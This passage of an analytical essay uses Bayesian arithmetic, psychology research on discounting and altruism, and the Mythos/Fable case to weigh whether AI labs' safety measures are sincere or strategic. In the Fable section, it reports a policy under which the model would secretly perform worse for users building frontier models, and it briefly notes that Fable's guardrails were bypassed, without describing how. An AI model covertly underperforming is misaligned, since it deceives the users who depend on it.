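Of the 200 labs with both causes, 128 would have acted on either one alone, so their acts are overdetermined. Another 32 were moved only by their concern and 32 only by the gain, while the remaining 8 did nothing. The 240 unconcerned labs that took the measure were also moved only by the gain. All 592 measures can now be divided among the three accounts defined at the start:

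| What moved the lab | Before learning of the gain | After learning of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Concern alone (sincere account) | 32% | 7% |
| Both (mixed account) | 22% | 30% |
| Gain alone (strategic account) | 46% | 63% |

The critic is right that once a large benefit comes to light, the lab is unlikely to have acted from concern alone. But some of the probability that the sincere account loses goes to the mixed account, which becomes more likely than it was before. Someone who treats all evidence against the sincere account as evidence for the strategic one will overlook this.

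### Likelihood ratios

Nobody knows what share of labs is sincere, and the 40% in the example is only a starting point. A harsh critic might start at 10% and a loyal employee at 80%. They can still use the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is on one account than on another, to agree on how much a piece of evidence should move them.

In the example, 88% of concerned labs and 40% of unconcerned ones take the measure, so taking it has a likelihood ratio of 2.2 in favour of concern. The outsider multiplies the starting odds of 40 to 60 by 2.2 and gets 88 to 60, which is the same probability of 0.59 as before. Among labs that stand to gain, 96% of the concerned ones and 80% of the unconcerned ones take the measure, so the ratio is only 1.2.

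The harsh critic's confidence that the lab is sincere rises from 0.10 to 0.20 when he sees the measure, then falls to 0.12 when he hears about the gain. The employee's rises from 0.80 to 0.90, then falls to 0.83. They end up about as far apart as they began, and neither has made a mistake. It would be a mistake for the critic to say that the measure proves the lab is cynical, or for the employee to say that it proves the lab is sincere.

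The same reasoning applies to accusations. Sam Altman's rivalry with Anthropic makes his accusation about Mythos weaker evidence against the company, but it doesn't make Anthropic more likely to be sincere than it was before he spoke.

### What independence assumes

The example combines its causes by a rule that psychologists call the noisy-or. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* that this rule rests on two assumptions: the presence of one cause doesn't make the other more or less likely, and each cause works equally well whether or not the other is present. Either assumption can be false for AI labs.

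Suppose that 60% of unconcerned labs stand to gain from the measure but only 35% of concerned ones do. This could happen if unconcerned labs pick their safety measures for publicity while concerned labs pick whatever seems to reduce the danger. Then 360 unconcerned labs and 140 concerned ones stand to gain. Of these, 288 unconcerned labs and about 134 concerned ones take the measure. An outsider who sees the measure and learns of the gain should give the lab a 0.32 chance of being concerned, down from the 0.40 he started with.

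In this version the benefit is evidence against sincerity, but only because of the correlation. Knowing only that a lab stands to gain would lower the probability of sincerity to 0.28, and seeing the lab take the measure would then raise it to 0.32. A critic who infers insincerity from the benefit therefore has to argue that insincere labs benefit more often than sincere ones.

The correlation could also run the other way, with sincere labs earning more from caution than pretenders do, if customers are fairly good at telling which suppliers are careful. With the two percentages swapped, the outsider's confidence in the lab's sincerity ends at 0.58. Daniela Amodei's claim that the market rewards safety fits this version, provided that customers can tell real safety from the appearance of it. Nobody can settle the matter by counting, because there are only a handful of leading labs and no independent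 list of which ones are sincere.

When two causes are strongly correlated, discounting can reverse. Cruz and colleagues imagine several kinds of mosquito that carry the same fever. If a patient has the fever and tests show a bite from one kind, he should usually think a bite from another kind is less likely. But if two kinds bite rarely and nearly always together, finding one bite makes the other more likely.

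The assumption that each cause works by itself fails in the last row of the earlier table of motives, where the lab acted only because it had both motives. If a measure happens only when a concerned safety team and an eager sales team both want it, anyone who sees the measure can infer that the concern was there. Learning about the benefit afterwards gives no reason to doubt this. The benefit should lower confidence in the lab's sincerity only to the extent that it could have produced the measure without the concern.

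### A pattern of choices

An outsider can't learn much about a lab's motives from a single profitable measure, since a likelihood ratio of 1.2 means that a concerned lab is only 1.2 times as likely to adopt it as an unconcerned one. Measures that bring the lab no gain are more informative, especially when there are several.

Suppose a lab could take five unprofitable safety measures and declines them all. A strategic lab would decline each one with probability 0.9, since it might occasionally misjudge what pays. A sincere lab would decline each with probability 0.4, because even a worried company finds some precautions too expensive or not worth the trouble. The chance of five refusals is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, for the strategic lab and 0.4⁵, or about 0.01, for the sincere one, a likelihood ratio of about 58 to 1 in favour of the strategic account. If these were the only two possibilities,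 an outsider who had given the lab a 0.44 chance of being sincere should now lower that to just over 0.01.

A lab with mixed motives falls between the sincere lab and the strategic one. It cares about the danger but often needs some private benefit before it acts, so it might decline each unprofitable measure with probability 0.65. Five refusals then favour the strategic account over the mixed one by only about 5 to 1, and the mixed account over the sincere one by about 11 to 1. Such a record nearly rules out a lab that would make large sacrifices for safety, but it leaves a fair chance that the lab's concern is real but limited.

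A critic who counts refusals as evidence of cynicism must also count acceptances as evidence of sincerity. If the lab adopted one of the five measures, the ratio in favour of the cynical account drops from 58 to about 4. If it adopted two, the record favours the sincere account by about 3 to 1. Adopting one unprofitable measure is therefore substantial evidence of sincerity, which is the idea behind what economists call a costly signal.

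The figure of 58 can also easily be too high. The calculation treats the five refusals as separate decisions, but if a single shortage of cash caused them all, together they are hardly stronger evidence than one refusal, which has a ratio of 2.25. The calculation also assumes that the critic didn't pick the five refusals out of fifty decisions, and that a worried lab would have had good reason to take the measures. If sincere labs thought most of the measures useless and declined each with probability 0.8, the ratio for all five would be only 1.8. Heidy Khlaaf criticizes Anthropic for dropping a commitment, and how much that one choice counts as evidence depends on how likely a worried lab would have been to keep the commitment.

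### How people actually discount

Psychologists argued for decades about whether people discount too much or too little, without an agreed standard for the right amount. Michael Morris and Richard Larrick supplied a standard in 1995. According to Khemlani and Oppenheimer's summary of that work, the right amount depends on how common the cause was to begin with, how reliably each cause produces the effect, whether the causes tend to occur together, and how many possible causes there are. Morris and Larrick found that discounting is warranted under most, but not all, sets of assumptions about causes.

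Morris and Larrick then tested people against this standard by returning to a well-known experiment from the 1960s, in which participants read an essay in favour of Fidel Castro. Even when participants knew that the writer had been told which side to take, they tended to think that he really supported Castro. Psychologists treated this as a mistake because they assumed that anyone told to write such an essay would write it. Morris and Larrick asked their own participants how likely that was. According to *The Cognitive Processing of Causal Knowledge* (2013), the participants thought it highly probable but not certain, and given these beliefs, they lowered their confidence in the writer's sincerity by about the right amount.

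Someone who still believes in a lab's concern after hearing about the benefit may be reasoning just as well as someone who doubts it. He may think the benefit wouldn't have been enough to make an unconcerned lab act the same way. Asking him about that would be more useful than calling him naive.

Other researchers have found that people discount too little. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* lists this among three well-known errors in reasoning about causes. A small online experiment by Cruz and colleagues, using their mosquito example, suggested that people discount less when they think the causes interact, or when the correct adjustment is too small to seem worth making. People may notice a drop from 0.59 to 0.44 but miss one from 0.90 to 0.83.

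There is also evidence of the opposite error. Khemlani and Oppenheimer cite some studies in which people's confidence in the original cause returned to its starting level, and others in which it fell below that level. They call the first result "explaining away" and reserve "discounting" for the second. They also describe theories that could explain why people go too far. Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross thought that people treat causes as competing for a fixed supply of causal strength, so one cause can gain strength only if another loses it. David Kanouse thought that finding a cause takes effort and that people stop looking once they have an acceptable one. A reader who has settled on marketing as the explanation may feel no need to ask whether the lab was also afraid.

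Some of the apparent discounting comes from how researchers ask their questions. In a 1998 review, John McClure objected to the common practice of having people rate two causes on a single scale with one cause at each end. On such a scale, people can't rate one cause higher without rating the other lower, and many discounting effects disappeared when researchers stopped using it. A pollster who asks whether a lab's warnings are "genuine concern" or "a marketing ploy" makes the same mistake. Respondents will seem to think the motives exclude each other because they had no way to answer "both".

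### Tainted altruism

A private benefit can count more heavily against an act when people judge how good it was than when they judge what caused it. In *Tainted Altruism*, Newman and Cain (2014) had adults read about a man who volunteered several hours a week at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Some read that she worked at a homeless shelter, and others that she worked at a coffee shop. His motive was equally selfish in both stories, but readers rated his morality lower when his work also helped homeless people, at 4.75 on a nine-point scale compared with 5.62 for the coffee shop.

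This result can't be a mistake about discounting, because the stories gave the motive and participants didn't have to infer it. The result also appeared only when participants read just one story. Those who read both rated the two men as about equally moral and recognised that the work at the shelter did more good.

Newman and Cain traced the effect to what people compare the act with. In another experiment, a shop owner who wanted more customers either gave millions to charity or spent the money on advertising. Readers rated the donor 5.70 and the advertiser 6.34, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Then the researchers reminded some readers that the donor could have bought advertising instead, in which case charity would have got nothing, and reminded others that the advertiser could have given the money away. The donor's rating rose to 6.53 and the advertiser's fell to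 5.49. Without a reminder, people seem to compare a self-interested donor with a selfless one, but don't think to compare an advertiser with someone who gives.

The bias can be expensive for a charity. Participants who imagined running one could hire a for-profit fundraiser who took a percentage, or a cheaper fundraiser who raised less. On average, they would forgo about $173,000 for their cause before hiring the for-profit fundraiser. Participants who imagined raising the same money for a corporation would forgo about $59,000.

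Newman and Cain's last experiment is the closest to the case of AI labs, because it used a real company and left its motives open. The clothing chain Gap had pledged half of the profits on certain products to fighting disease. People who read only general information about Gap rated its morality at 5.86, and people who also read about the pledge rated it at 7.12. When one more sentence pointed out that Gap kept the other half, the rating was 5.93. This pattern is much like the movement from 0.40 to 0.59 to 0.44 in the invented example. Mentioning the profit cancelled the moral credit Gap had earned from the pledge but did no further damage to its moral rating. But on a combined measure of liking, trust and willingness to buy, the campaign with a visible profit left Gap worse off than no campaign, with a score of 5.16 compared with 5.74 among people who knew nothing about the campaign.

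The effect has held up well. In *The tainted altruism effect*, Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022) ran a preregistered replication of the shop-owner and fundraiser experiments with 501 people chosen to resemble the US population. The donor scored 5.28 and the advertiser 6.76, a larger gap than in the original, and the reminders reversed it again. Participants also rated the donor as more deceptive than the advertiser (5.06 against 3.36), although both had the same commercial aim.

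Hafenbrädl (2026), in *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, thinks this impression of deceit explains the effect. On his theory, people reserve praise and trust for those who sacrifice something to help others, and they resent anyone who seems to claim these rewards without a sacrifice. He repeated the volunteering experiment with 798 Americans, who again judged the man at the shelter more harshly (4.63 against 5.33). In a new version, the man told the woman beforehand that he was there only because he wanted to date her, and the two ratings were almost identical (5.07 and 5.09).

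Hafenbrädl also tested the theory with real money. Participants had 30 cents and could send some of it to a stranger, who would receive three times as much and decide how much to return. Some of the strangers had donated to charity only after the researcher offered them a bonus for it. When such a stranger mentioned the donation but not the bonus, participants sent 5.6 cents less than they had been willing to send before knowing anything about him. When he mentioned both, the drop was 2.6 cents. For strangers who had refused to donate, the drop was 4.6 cents, which is not reliably different from the drop for donors who hid the bonus.

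A lab that advertises its restraint and says nothing about the commercial advantage is like the secretive donor, and it should expect some resentment even if its concern is real. A lab that openly says caution is good for business, as Daniela Amodei did, should expect less. But confessing did not make the man at the shelter any less selfish, and a lab that cares nothing about the danger could be just as candid. Candour may therefore win the public's goodwill without giving anyone much more reason to believe in the lab's concern.

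## When the cynical reading cannot be tested

This arithmetic assumes that critics will think better of a lab when the evidence favours it, but some never do. They call it advertising when a lab withholds a model, and if the lab releases the model, they say it can't have believed its own warnings. A claim is unfalsifiable if the people who hold it allow no possible observation to count against it. Such a claim can't be tested in the ordinary way. Queensborough Community College's *Teleological Theories* describes that test as working out something that could not happen if the theory were true, then checking whether it happens.

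The accusation that Anthropic restricted Mythos to advertise it can be tested. It explains one measure as strategy, and it implies that the company would have released the model if no outsider would have learned of the restriction. Minutes of the decision, or testimony from a former employee with no reason to flatter the company, could contradict that.

Evidence can shift even a strong presumption of self-interest, though less easily than a weak one. Suppose a critic starts out 95% sure that a lab is insincere. The lab then makes three separate decisions, each four times as likely from a sincere lab as from an insincere one. The critic's confidence should fall to 83%, then 54%, then 23%.

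Another critic also starts at 95% but stays there through all three decisions, because each time he thinks of a new selfish reason for what the lab did. His version of the cynical reading cannot be tested. Until some evidence arrives, he sounds exactly like the merely suspicious critic, and the only way to tell them apart is to ask each what would make him less confident.

### The rule on opposite evidence

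Suppose a critic is 70% confident that a lab's talk of danger is insincere. The lab has a dangerous new model, and he thinks there is an even chance that the lab will withhold it. If it does, he will regard this as a stunt and become 80% confident. He has then committed himself, whether he knows it or not, to being only 60% confident if the lab releases the model. His confidence today has to equal the average of the two levels he might end up at, weighted by how probable he thinks each outcome is:

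0.70 = (0.5 × 0.80) + (0.5 × 0.60)

Suppose a critic is 70% confident in the cynical reading today, but would be 80% confident whether the lab released its model or withheld it. He should already be 80% confident, and neither decision should change that. He may be right about the lab, but he can't cite the withheld model as evidence.

Withholding can raise his confidence from 70% to 80% only if he thinks that insincere labs withhold such models about 57% of the time and sincere ones about 33%. But one would expect worried labs to withhold dangerous models more often than indifferent ones. He may think that sincere labs fix a dangerous model quietly and never make a show of holding it back. That could be true, but he has to argue for it.

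The rise and fall in the critic's confidence can differ in size. If he had given withholding only a 10% chance, he could go up to 80% when it happened and down to 69% when it didn't. If he had given it a 90% chance, he couldn't go up to 80%, because his confidence would then have to fall below zero after a release. Someone who says he always knew the lab would withhold can't also treat the withholding as strong new evidence.

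A critic can sometimes be justified in counting both the release of a model and a loud decision to withhold it as evidence against the lab. Suppose he is 70% confident in the cynical reading. He sees a 50% chance that the lab releases the model, a 40% chance that it withholds the model loudly, with interviews and warnings, and a 10% chance that it withholds the model quietly. A release can then raise his confidence to 72% and a loud withholding can raise it to 80%, provided that a quiet withholding would lower it to 20%. But outsiders seldom hear about models that labs shelve quietly, so this critic will hardly ever see the one outcome that could change his mind.

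### Lincoln and the pigs

The best-known theory that people accuse of being unfalsifiable in this way is psychological egoism, which holds that everything anyone does is ultimately for their own benefit. Egoists admit that people want their friends to be happy, but say people want this only as a means to their own happiness. The philosopher Joel Feinberg wrote an essay against the theory for his students in 1958 and reprinted it for decades.

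One argument for egoism is that every action comes from the agent's own desires. Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, answers that this truism doesn't prove egoism, because whether a desire is selfish depends on its aim, not on who has it. Another argument is that people feel pleasure when they get what they want, so pleasure must have been their goal. Feinberg answers with William James's example of an ocean liner, which burns coal all the way across the Atlantic although nobody thinks that is the purpose of the voyage. Critics make the same mistake when they infer a lab's motive directly from its benefit.

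Feinberg then retells a possibly apocryphal story about Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln was telling a fellow passenger on a coach that all men do good out of selfishness. As they crossed a bridge, they saw a sow making a terrible noise because her piglets were drowning in the mud. Lincoln stopped the coach, ran back and lifted the piglets out. His companion asked where the selfishness came in, and Lincoln replied that it had been "the very essence of selfishness", since he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had left the old sow worrying.

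Feinberg answers that Lincoln could not have got peace of mind from rescuing the pigs unless he already cared about them. An indifferent man would have ridden on in comfort. But this argument proves less than Feinberg thought. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* explains, Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson object that this kind of reasoning shows only that a person wanted the thing that pleased him, not why he wanted it. An egoist can say that Lincoln wanted peace of mind above everything, and wanted the pigs safe as a way of getting it.

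Part of Feinberg's point still applies to AI labs. Caution helps a lab recruit researchers who fear the technology, but only if their fear is real. A critic who says that a lab withheld a model to keep its staff from leaving therefore concedes that the staff are sincere. If those staff also help decide what the lab releases, the critic concedes that some of the people making the decision are sincere. The argument doesn't apply to benefits such as sales to banks, because banks will pay a lab that only pretends to care if they can't tell the difference.

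Feinberg is more respectful of egoists who appeal to self-deception. They argue that because people often believe they are pursuing something noble when they really want admiration, people may be mistaken every time they think their motives are unselfish. Feinberg calls this argument "not fallacious, but inconclusive". Any act of kindness might be selfish without the person knowing it, but showing that every such act is selfish would take a great deal of evidence, which Feinberg thought nobody had. The founders of AI labs may well hold convenient beliefs about their own importance, but a critic who says they do needs more evidence than the general fact that people deceive themselves.

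Feinberg next asks what egoists mean by pleasure. If they mean pleasant sensations, their theory is testable and false. People mostly take baths to get clean, and Christian martyrs did not face the lions for pleasant sensations. If egoists mean the satisfaction of getting what one wants, their claim is that people desire only the satisfaction of their desires, which are themselves desires for satisfaction, and so on without end, so the theory no longer specifies what people want.

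The meaning of "self-interest" can also shift. If it means profit over the next two years, a single safety measure that the lab expected to lose money on would count against the cynical reading. If it also covers influence, good relations with officials and the founders' wish to think well of themselves, no measure could count against it, because a lab always wants something out of what it does. A critic may make the accusation using the narrow meaning, then defend it using the broad one. But the broad claim would also be true of a hospital or a monastery, so it is no longer an accusation.

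Feinberg's final point is that a person understands a factual claim only if they know how to recognise evidence against it. According to *Hauptli's Supplement on Feinberg's "Psychological Egoism"* (Hauptli, 2013), Feinberg suspects that egoists who can't describe an unselfish act have redefined "selfish" to mean "motivated", which reduces their theory to the claim that all motivated acts are motivated. Anyone who adopted this usage would still need separate names for "selfish" acts that aim at other people's good and those that aim at the agent's own, which would restore the old distinction.

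Hauptli questions this argument, using a point from the philosopher J. L. Mackie. If everything in the world were red, we would never notice redness or have a word for it, but everything would still be red. In the same way, every act might be selfish even if the word "selfish" needs a contrast to be useful. For labs, the contrast is at least easy to describe. It would be a lab that gives up a fortune to avoid a danger and tells nobody. A cynic who says no lab has ever done this is making a factual claim that somebody could check. Egoists can make a checkable claim too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that their theory rules out any desire for another person's good that doesn't rest on a desire for one's own, and the psychologist Daniel Batson has run experiments to look for such a desire.

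### Dulles and the Soviet Union

Unfalsifiable readings of motive also turn up in foreign policy, where they can do more harm. The political scientist Ole Holsti did a case study of how John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, saw the Soviet Union. The study led to what political psychologists call the inherent bad faith model. People who think this way presume that their opponent is implacably hostile. They dismiss its friendly acts as propaganda, attribute them to weakness or ignore them.

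In May 1956, for instance, the Soviet government announced it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. Dulles told reporters he would rather the men stood guard than made atomic bombs. His worry was plausible, because a country short of workers might well move soldiers into arms factories. But if an increase of 1.2 million men would have made him more certain of Soviet hostility, by the rule on opposite evidence the cut should have made him at least slightly less certain.

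Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, starts from the idea that a decision-maker acts on his image of a situation rather than the situation itself. He quotes the economist Kenneth Boulding's description of how people see nations: "the enemy is all bad, one's own nation is of spotless virtue". A government that explains away everything good about its rival usually uses the same flexible reasoning to explain away everything bad about itself.

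Douglas Stuart and Harvey Starr reconsidered the model in 1981, comparing Dulles with John F. Kennedy and Henry Kissinger. All three had to judge Soviet intentions from much the same kinds of evidence, such as speeches, troop numbers and offers to negotiate. If one changed his estimate after a conciliatory act and another didn't, some of the difference probably came from the men themselves. The comparison can't be exact, though, because the Soviet Union had changed between Dulles's time and the 1970s. Critics of AI labs are hard to compare for the same reason, since someone who formed an opinion of OpenAI in 2019 was judging a different company from the one later critics judged.

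Ullrich, in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation*, finds that Dulles and President Eisenhower did alter their perceptions of the Soviet Union and its ideology, but only in 1956, after years of change following Stalin's death. On this evidence, Dulles's presumption was extremely strong but not strictly unfalsifiable, though nobody could have been sure of that in 1954. Critics who have watched a lab for two or three years without changing their view may likewise just be slow to change it.

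Dulles could also have defended some of his conduct without defending his beliefs. If trusting a hostile power could destroy a country, and distrusting a friendly one costs only money, then it makes sense to prepare for hostility even when it is unlikely. A regulator can reason the same way about AI labs and demand inspections on the assumption that every lab is insincere. This is a policy for dealing with uncertainty, and it becomes a mistake only when someone treats the assumption as a finding about the labs.

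### Mythos, Fable and GPT-2

AI labs withheld models and later released them well before Mythos. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs of English, but held back the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce spam and false news. Some researchers accused the company of hyping an ordinary advance. OpenAI released progressively larger versions, then the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

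OpenAI may have overestimated the danger of GPT-2, which people still cite as a false alarm, but that doesn't show whether anyone there believed in the danger. OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so if the warning was advertising, it must have been aimed at investors and recruits. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark both worked on GPT-2 before they left to found Anthropic, so they were giving this sort of warning before they had a model to sell. This is modest evidence that their warnings don't depend on sales.

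According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. It gave selected technology partners access under a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could get ahead before models with similar abilities reached less responsible people. Sam Altman called the launch "clearly incredible marketing".

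Two months later Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with guardrails, to the public. Ben Thompson wrote that June in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that he sympathised with the cynics, and asked on their behalf, "if Mythos is so dangerous, why even release Fable in the first place"? Somebody had apparently found a way round the guardrails soon after the launch. The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, and the company disabled Fable and Mythos 5 for all customers while it disputed the order. White House officials suggested that Anthropic's leaders were being casual about national security.

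Within about ten weeks, critics had accused Anthropic both of exaggerating the danger and of taking it too lightly. The two accusations came mostly from different people, and each can be tested on its own. As far as anyone has reported, Altman has not said that releasing Fable proved him right. But a reader who believes each critic in turn can end up with an untestable view that none of them holds.

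The sequence fits a marketing account and a caution account about equally well:

| What Anthropic did | Marketing account | Caution account |
|---|---|---|
| Gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners | Scarcity and alarm make the product famous | Defenders need time to fix their software |
| Released Fable two months later | The publicity has worked, so the company can collect the revenue | Guardrails now block the most dangerous uses |
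| Disputed the government's order | The order is costing it sales | The order does little for safety |

The left-hand column is very weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, because the caution and marketing accounts predict its contents about equally well (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Useful evidence would have to come from what happened between April and June. The caution account would gain support if Glasswing partners fixed a great many flaws and Fable's guardrails passed a test that Anthropic had set before it knew the result. The marketing account would gain support if a rival's launch determined the release date.

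Anthropic's defence of its guardrails can be tested, though only weakly. The company argued that narrow ways round them are inevitable, that the one the government had seen exposed only a few minor flaws already known to the public, and that no one had shown a universal method. Many failures would be consistent with this defence, but a universal method would have counted against it.

When it launched Fable, Anthropic announced that the model would secretly perform worse for anyone using it to develop frontier language models. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and said that it did not want to speed up developers who might lack adequate safeguards. It later said that Fable would instead pass such requests to an older model and tell the user. If the motive were marketing, we wouldn't expect Anthropic to secretly handicap a product that people pay for. A critic can say instead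 that Anthropic wanted to hamper its competitors, which would explain the policy quite well. As Stratechery quotes it, the policy made no exception for developers with good safeguards, which fits rivalry somewhat better than the stated reason, although Anthropic might reply that it can't tell careful developers from careless ones by their requests. But rivalry is a new hypothesis, and the critic's evidence for the marketing one doesn't support it.

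Anthropic also began keeping all Fable users' data for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it had promised not to keep. It said that it needed the data to catch people bypassing the guardrails and that it would not train models on it. Thompson suspects that if customers don't leave over the change, Anthropic will eventually start training on the data. This is the right kind of cynical prediction because it identifies what Anthropic would gain, and because Anthropic could prove it wrong by going long enough without training on the data.

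Thompson's wider theory is harder to test. He thinks that Anthropic sincerely believes in its safety reasons, and he calls their constant agreement with its business interests "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". He says the company needs customers, data and power. When the Department of War wanted to use Claude for any legal purpose, Anthropic refused and risked losing a customer. Thompson attributes the refusal to its wish for the final say over AI. If it had agreed, the need for customers would have explained that too. It is difficult to think of a decision that none of the three needs could explain.

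### The cynic's replies

A cynic accused of dogmatism can point to history. In 1954 American cigarette makers publicly promised to put people's health before every other consideration, and then disputed the evidence against smoking for decades. Given that record, a low opinion of corporate promises is a reasonable starting point, so the critic who began at 95% was not making a mistake. But the cigarette makers said their product was safe, while the AI labs say theirs may be catastrophic. The tobacco record therefore bears more directly on a lab that denies the danger. To judge a lab that advertises the danger, the cynic would do better to collect cases in which established firms called for regulation of their own industry, and count how often the rules ended up protecting them.

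His next reply is that scientists also protect their theories from awkward facts. They do, and this is one reason philosophers have heavily criticised falsifiability as a test of good science. When nineteenth-century astronomers saw that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where that planet must be and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit, they supposed that there was another planet, which they named Vulcan, but they never found it.

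When a safety measure seems to run against a lab's interests, a cynic may explain it by a benefit that no one has observed. He may be right, but he should say where to look for that benefit, for example in a contract the lab expected to win or its need to please a regulator. Each hidden benefit he adds also makes his explanation less probable. Suppose a lab takes three such measures, and each has a 30% chance of concealing a benefit large enough to explain it. The chance that all three do is under 3% if the benefits are independent, and higher if they tend to occur together. Sincerity is then a much simpler explanation than three hidden benefits.

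The cynical reading also appeals partly because it is simple, explaining everything labs do with one motive. David Hume complained that the love of simplicity had been "the source of much false reasoning in philosophy", in a passage about egoism that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A theory with fewer motives is preferable when it explains the facts equally well, but it loses that advantage once its defender has to invent a different benefit for each decision.

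The cynic's third reply is that an untestable claim may be true, and he is right. Perhaps every safety measure by every lab is self-interested in some way that nobody will ever detect. The claim's being untestable means only that a lab's conduct can't support it. He can go on believing it, but he can't offer the withholding of Mythos as proof. He also can't use the belief to predict what the lab will do next, so he can't help a regulator who wants to know whether a lab will keep a promise when it becomes expensive.

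The cynic's best reply is that the labs' defenders make an equally untestable argument when they say that a careful lab has to stay at the frontier. This argument can excuse a rushed release, a huge fundraising round or a weaker safety policy, because everything that makes money also helps the lab stay there. Defenders can describe withholding a model as caution and releasing it as a way to keep a careful lab at the frontier. Feinberg would ask them what an insincere lab would do differently.

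The same rule on opposite evidence applies to him. Suppose he was 60% confident in Anthropic's sincerity before April 2026, thought the company was equally likely to withhold or release Mythos, and went up to 70% when it withheld the model. He would then have had to go down to 50% if Anthropic had released it instead. He also has to consider the later release of Fable, which is a separate event. He has nothing to revise if he had expected a guarded version to follow within a few months, but if he had praised Anthropic for giving up the revenue for good, he has to withdraw some of that praise.

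The frontier argument can become testable if its defenders take it seriously. It excuses haste only when a lab is in danger of falling behind, so it implies that a lab with a comfortable lead will use some of it to be more cautious. If a lab is a year ahead and still releases each model as fast as it can, the argument doesn't explain its behaviour, and defenders should become less confident that the lab is sincere.

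### What each side would have to rule out

A critic who explains a lab's safety conduct as strategy should name the benefit before the lab acts and say roughly how large it is. If he thinks a lab withholds models for publicity, he should predict that it won't withhold one in secret and that it will stop once newspapers lose interest. If he thinks a lab supports regulation to burden smaller competitors, he should expect it to oppose a law that exempts them and falls only on the largest labs. If the lab supports such a law, he should count this against his explanation, at least until he finds independent evidence of some other benefit.

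Defenders of the sincere account have to say what the lab would give up for safety. "It cares about safety" is compatible with anything the lab does, so they need a claim that rules more out, such as "it would lose three months of sales rather than release a model that fails its own tests." They should also say in advance which reasons for abandoning a commitment they would accept. If a lab drops a rule because the rule proved useless, they would expect it to publish the evidence and replace the rule.

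The mixed account, that a lab is moved by both danger and profit, is the easiest to hold and the hardest to refute. Egoists say that all ultimate motives are self-interested, so a single exception would prove them wrong. Their opponents say only that some motives are not, so they can accept any number of selfish acts. Similarly, someone who holds the mixed account can attribute a lab's sacrifices to concern about danger and its sales to profit, and may feel vindicated whatever the lab does. To make a definite claim, they have to state a limit, such as that the lab will accept a delay of a few weeks for safety but not one of six months.

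Suppose that a lab is six months ahead of its rivals, that its newest model fails one of the lab's own safety tests, and that the press doesn't know the model exists. Fixing the model would take four months. The frontier argument doesn't justify releasing it unfixed, because the lab would still be ahead after the repair, so someone who thinks the lab's caution is sincere should predict that it will wait. A critic who thinks the caution is all publicity should predict a release, unless the failure is likely to leak or lose the lab customers. Someone who thinks the lab has mixed motives and will tolerate a delay of only a few weeks should predict a short delay and a partial repair. If all three write down their predictions before the lab decides, at least two of them will be wrong.

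## How other fields have separated self-interest from sincere concern

Psychologists and economists have tested claims about motives for decades, mostly by replacing "people are selfish" with a narrower claim. If a woman helps a stranger only because watching him suffer upsets her, she should leave when leaving is easier than helping. A researcher can test this by making it easier to leave and seeing whether she still helps.

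The psychologist Daniel Batson used this method to test psychological egoism. He started from a finding that egoists accept: people who feel empathy for someone in need are more likely to help. By "empathy" he meant feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness. An egoist can say that empathy makes another person's suffering unpleasant to watch, and that people help to end their own discomfort. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) defended the alternative, the empathy-altruism hypothesis, which holds that empathy makes people want to benefit the other person as an end in itself.

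### Elaine and the electric shocks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes an experiment that Batson's team ran in 1981. Students watched what they thought was live video of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while she did a task. Elaine was working for the researchers, and the video was a recording. After her second trial, she said that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the observing student whether she would take Elaine's place.

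The researchers told some students that anyone who refused could leave, and others that anyone who refused would have to watch eight more trials. They also varied how similar Elaine seemed to each student, because people tend to feel more empathy for those who resemble them. Each student saw a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, showing values and interests either very like the student's own or very different.

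| Empathy | Escape | Helping predicted if students want to end their own discomfort | Helping predicted if empathy makes them want to end Elaine's suffering | Students who volunteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Easy | Low | Low | 18% |
| Low | Hard | High | High | 64% |
| High | Easy | Low | High | 91% |
| High | Hard | High | High | 82% |

The two explanations disagree only about students who felt a lot of empathy and could easily leave. If the researchers had made everyone stay and watch, they could not have told which explanation was right. Each group had only 11 students, so the 91% is ten people. But Batson's team found the same pattern in further experiments that used another kind of need and another way of making escape easy.

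In one version of Batson's experiment, the researchers told students that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful", the highest of four levels. Even students with a lot of empathy then helped less when escape was easy, as an egoist would expect. Batson can say that their concern was real but weaker than their fear of pain. That answer could excuse any refusal and would be suspicious if he had thought of it afterwards, but his team predicted the result before running the experiment.

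### Other selfish explanations

Critics of the experiment pointed out that a student who leaves the building may keep thinking about Elaine. If students with a lot of empathy expect this, leaving is no escape for them, and egoism also predicts that they will stay and help. In 2009 Stocks and his colleagues tested this by varying how easy participants thought it would be to escape psychologically as well as physically. Participants who felt more empathy still helped more when they believed that psychological escape would be easy.

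In 1986 Batson's team tested whether people who feel empathy help because they fear what others will think of them if they don't. Participants read notes from a lonely first-year student called Janet Arnold and were then invited to spend time with her. Some believed that the experimenter would read Janet's notes too, and that both he and Janet would know if they refused. The others got the notes in a sealed envelope, returned their answers in another, and learned that if they said no, Janet would never know anyone had asked. Empathy still increased helping when refusals were secret, which it should not have done if fear of disapproval explained its effect.

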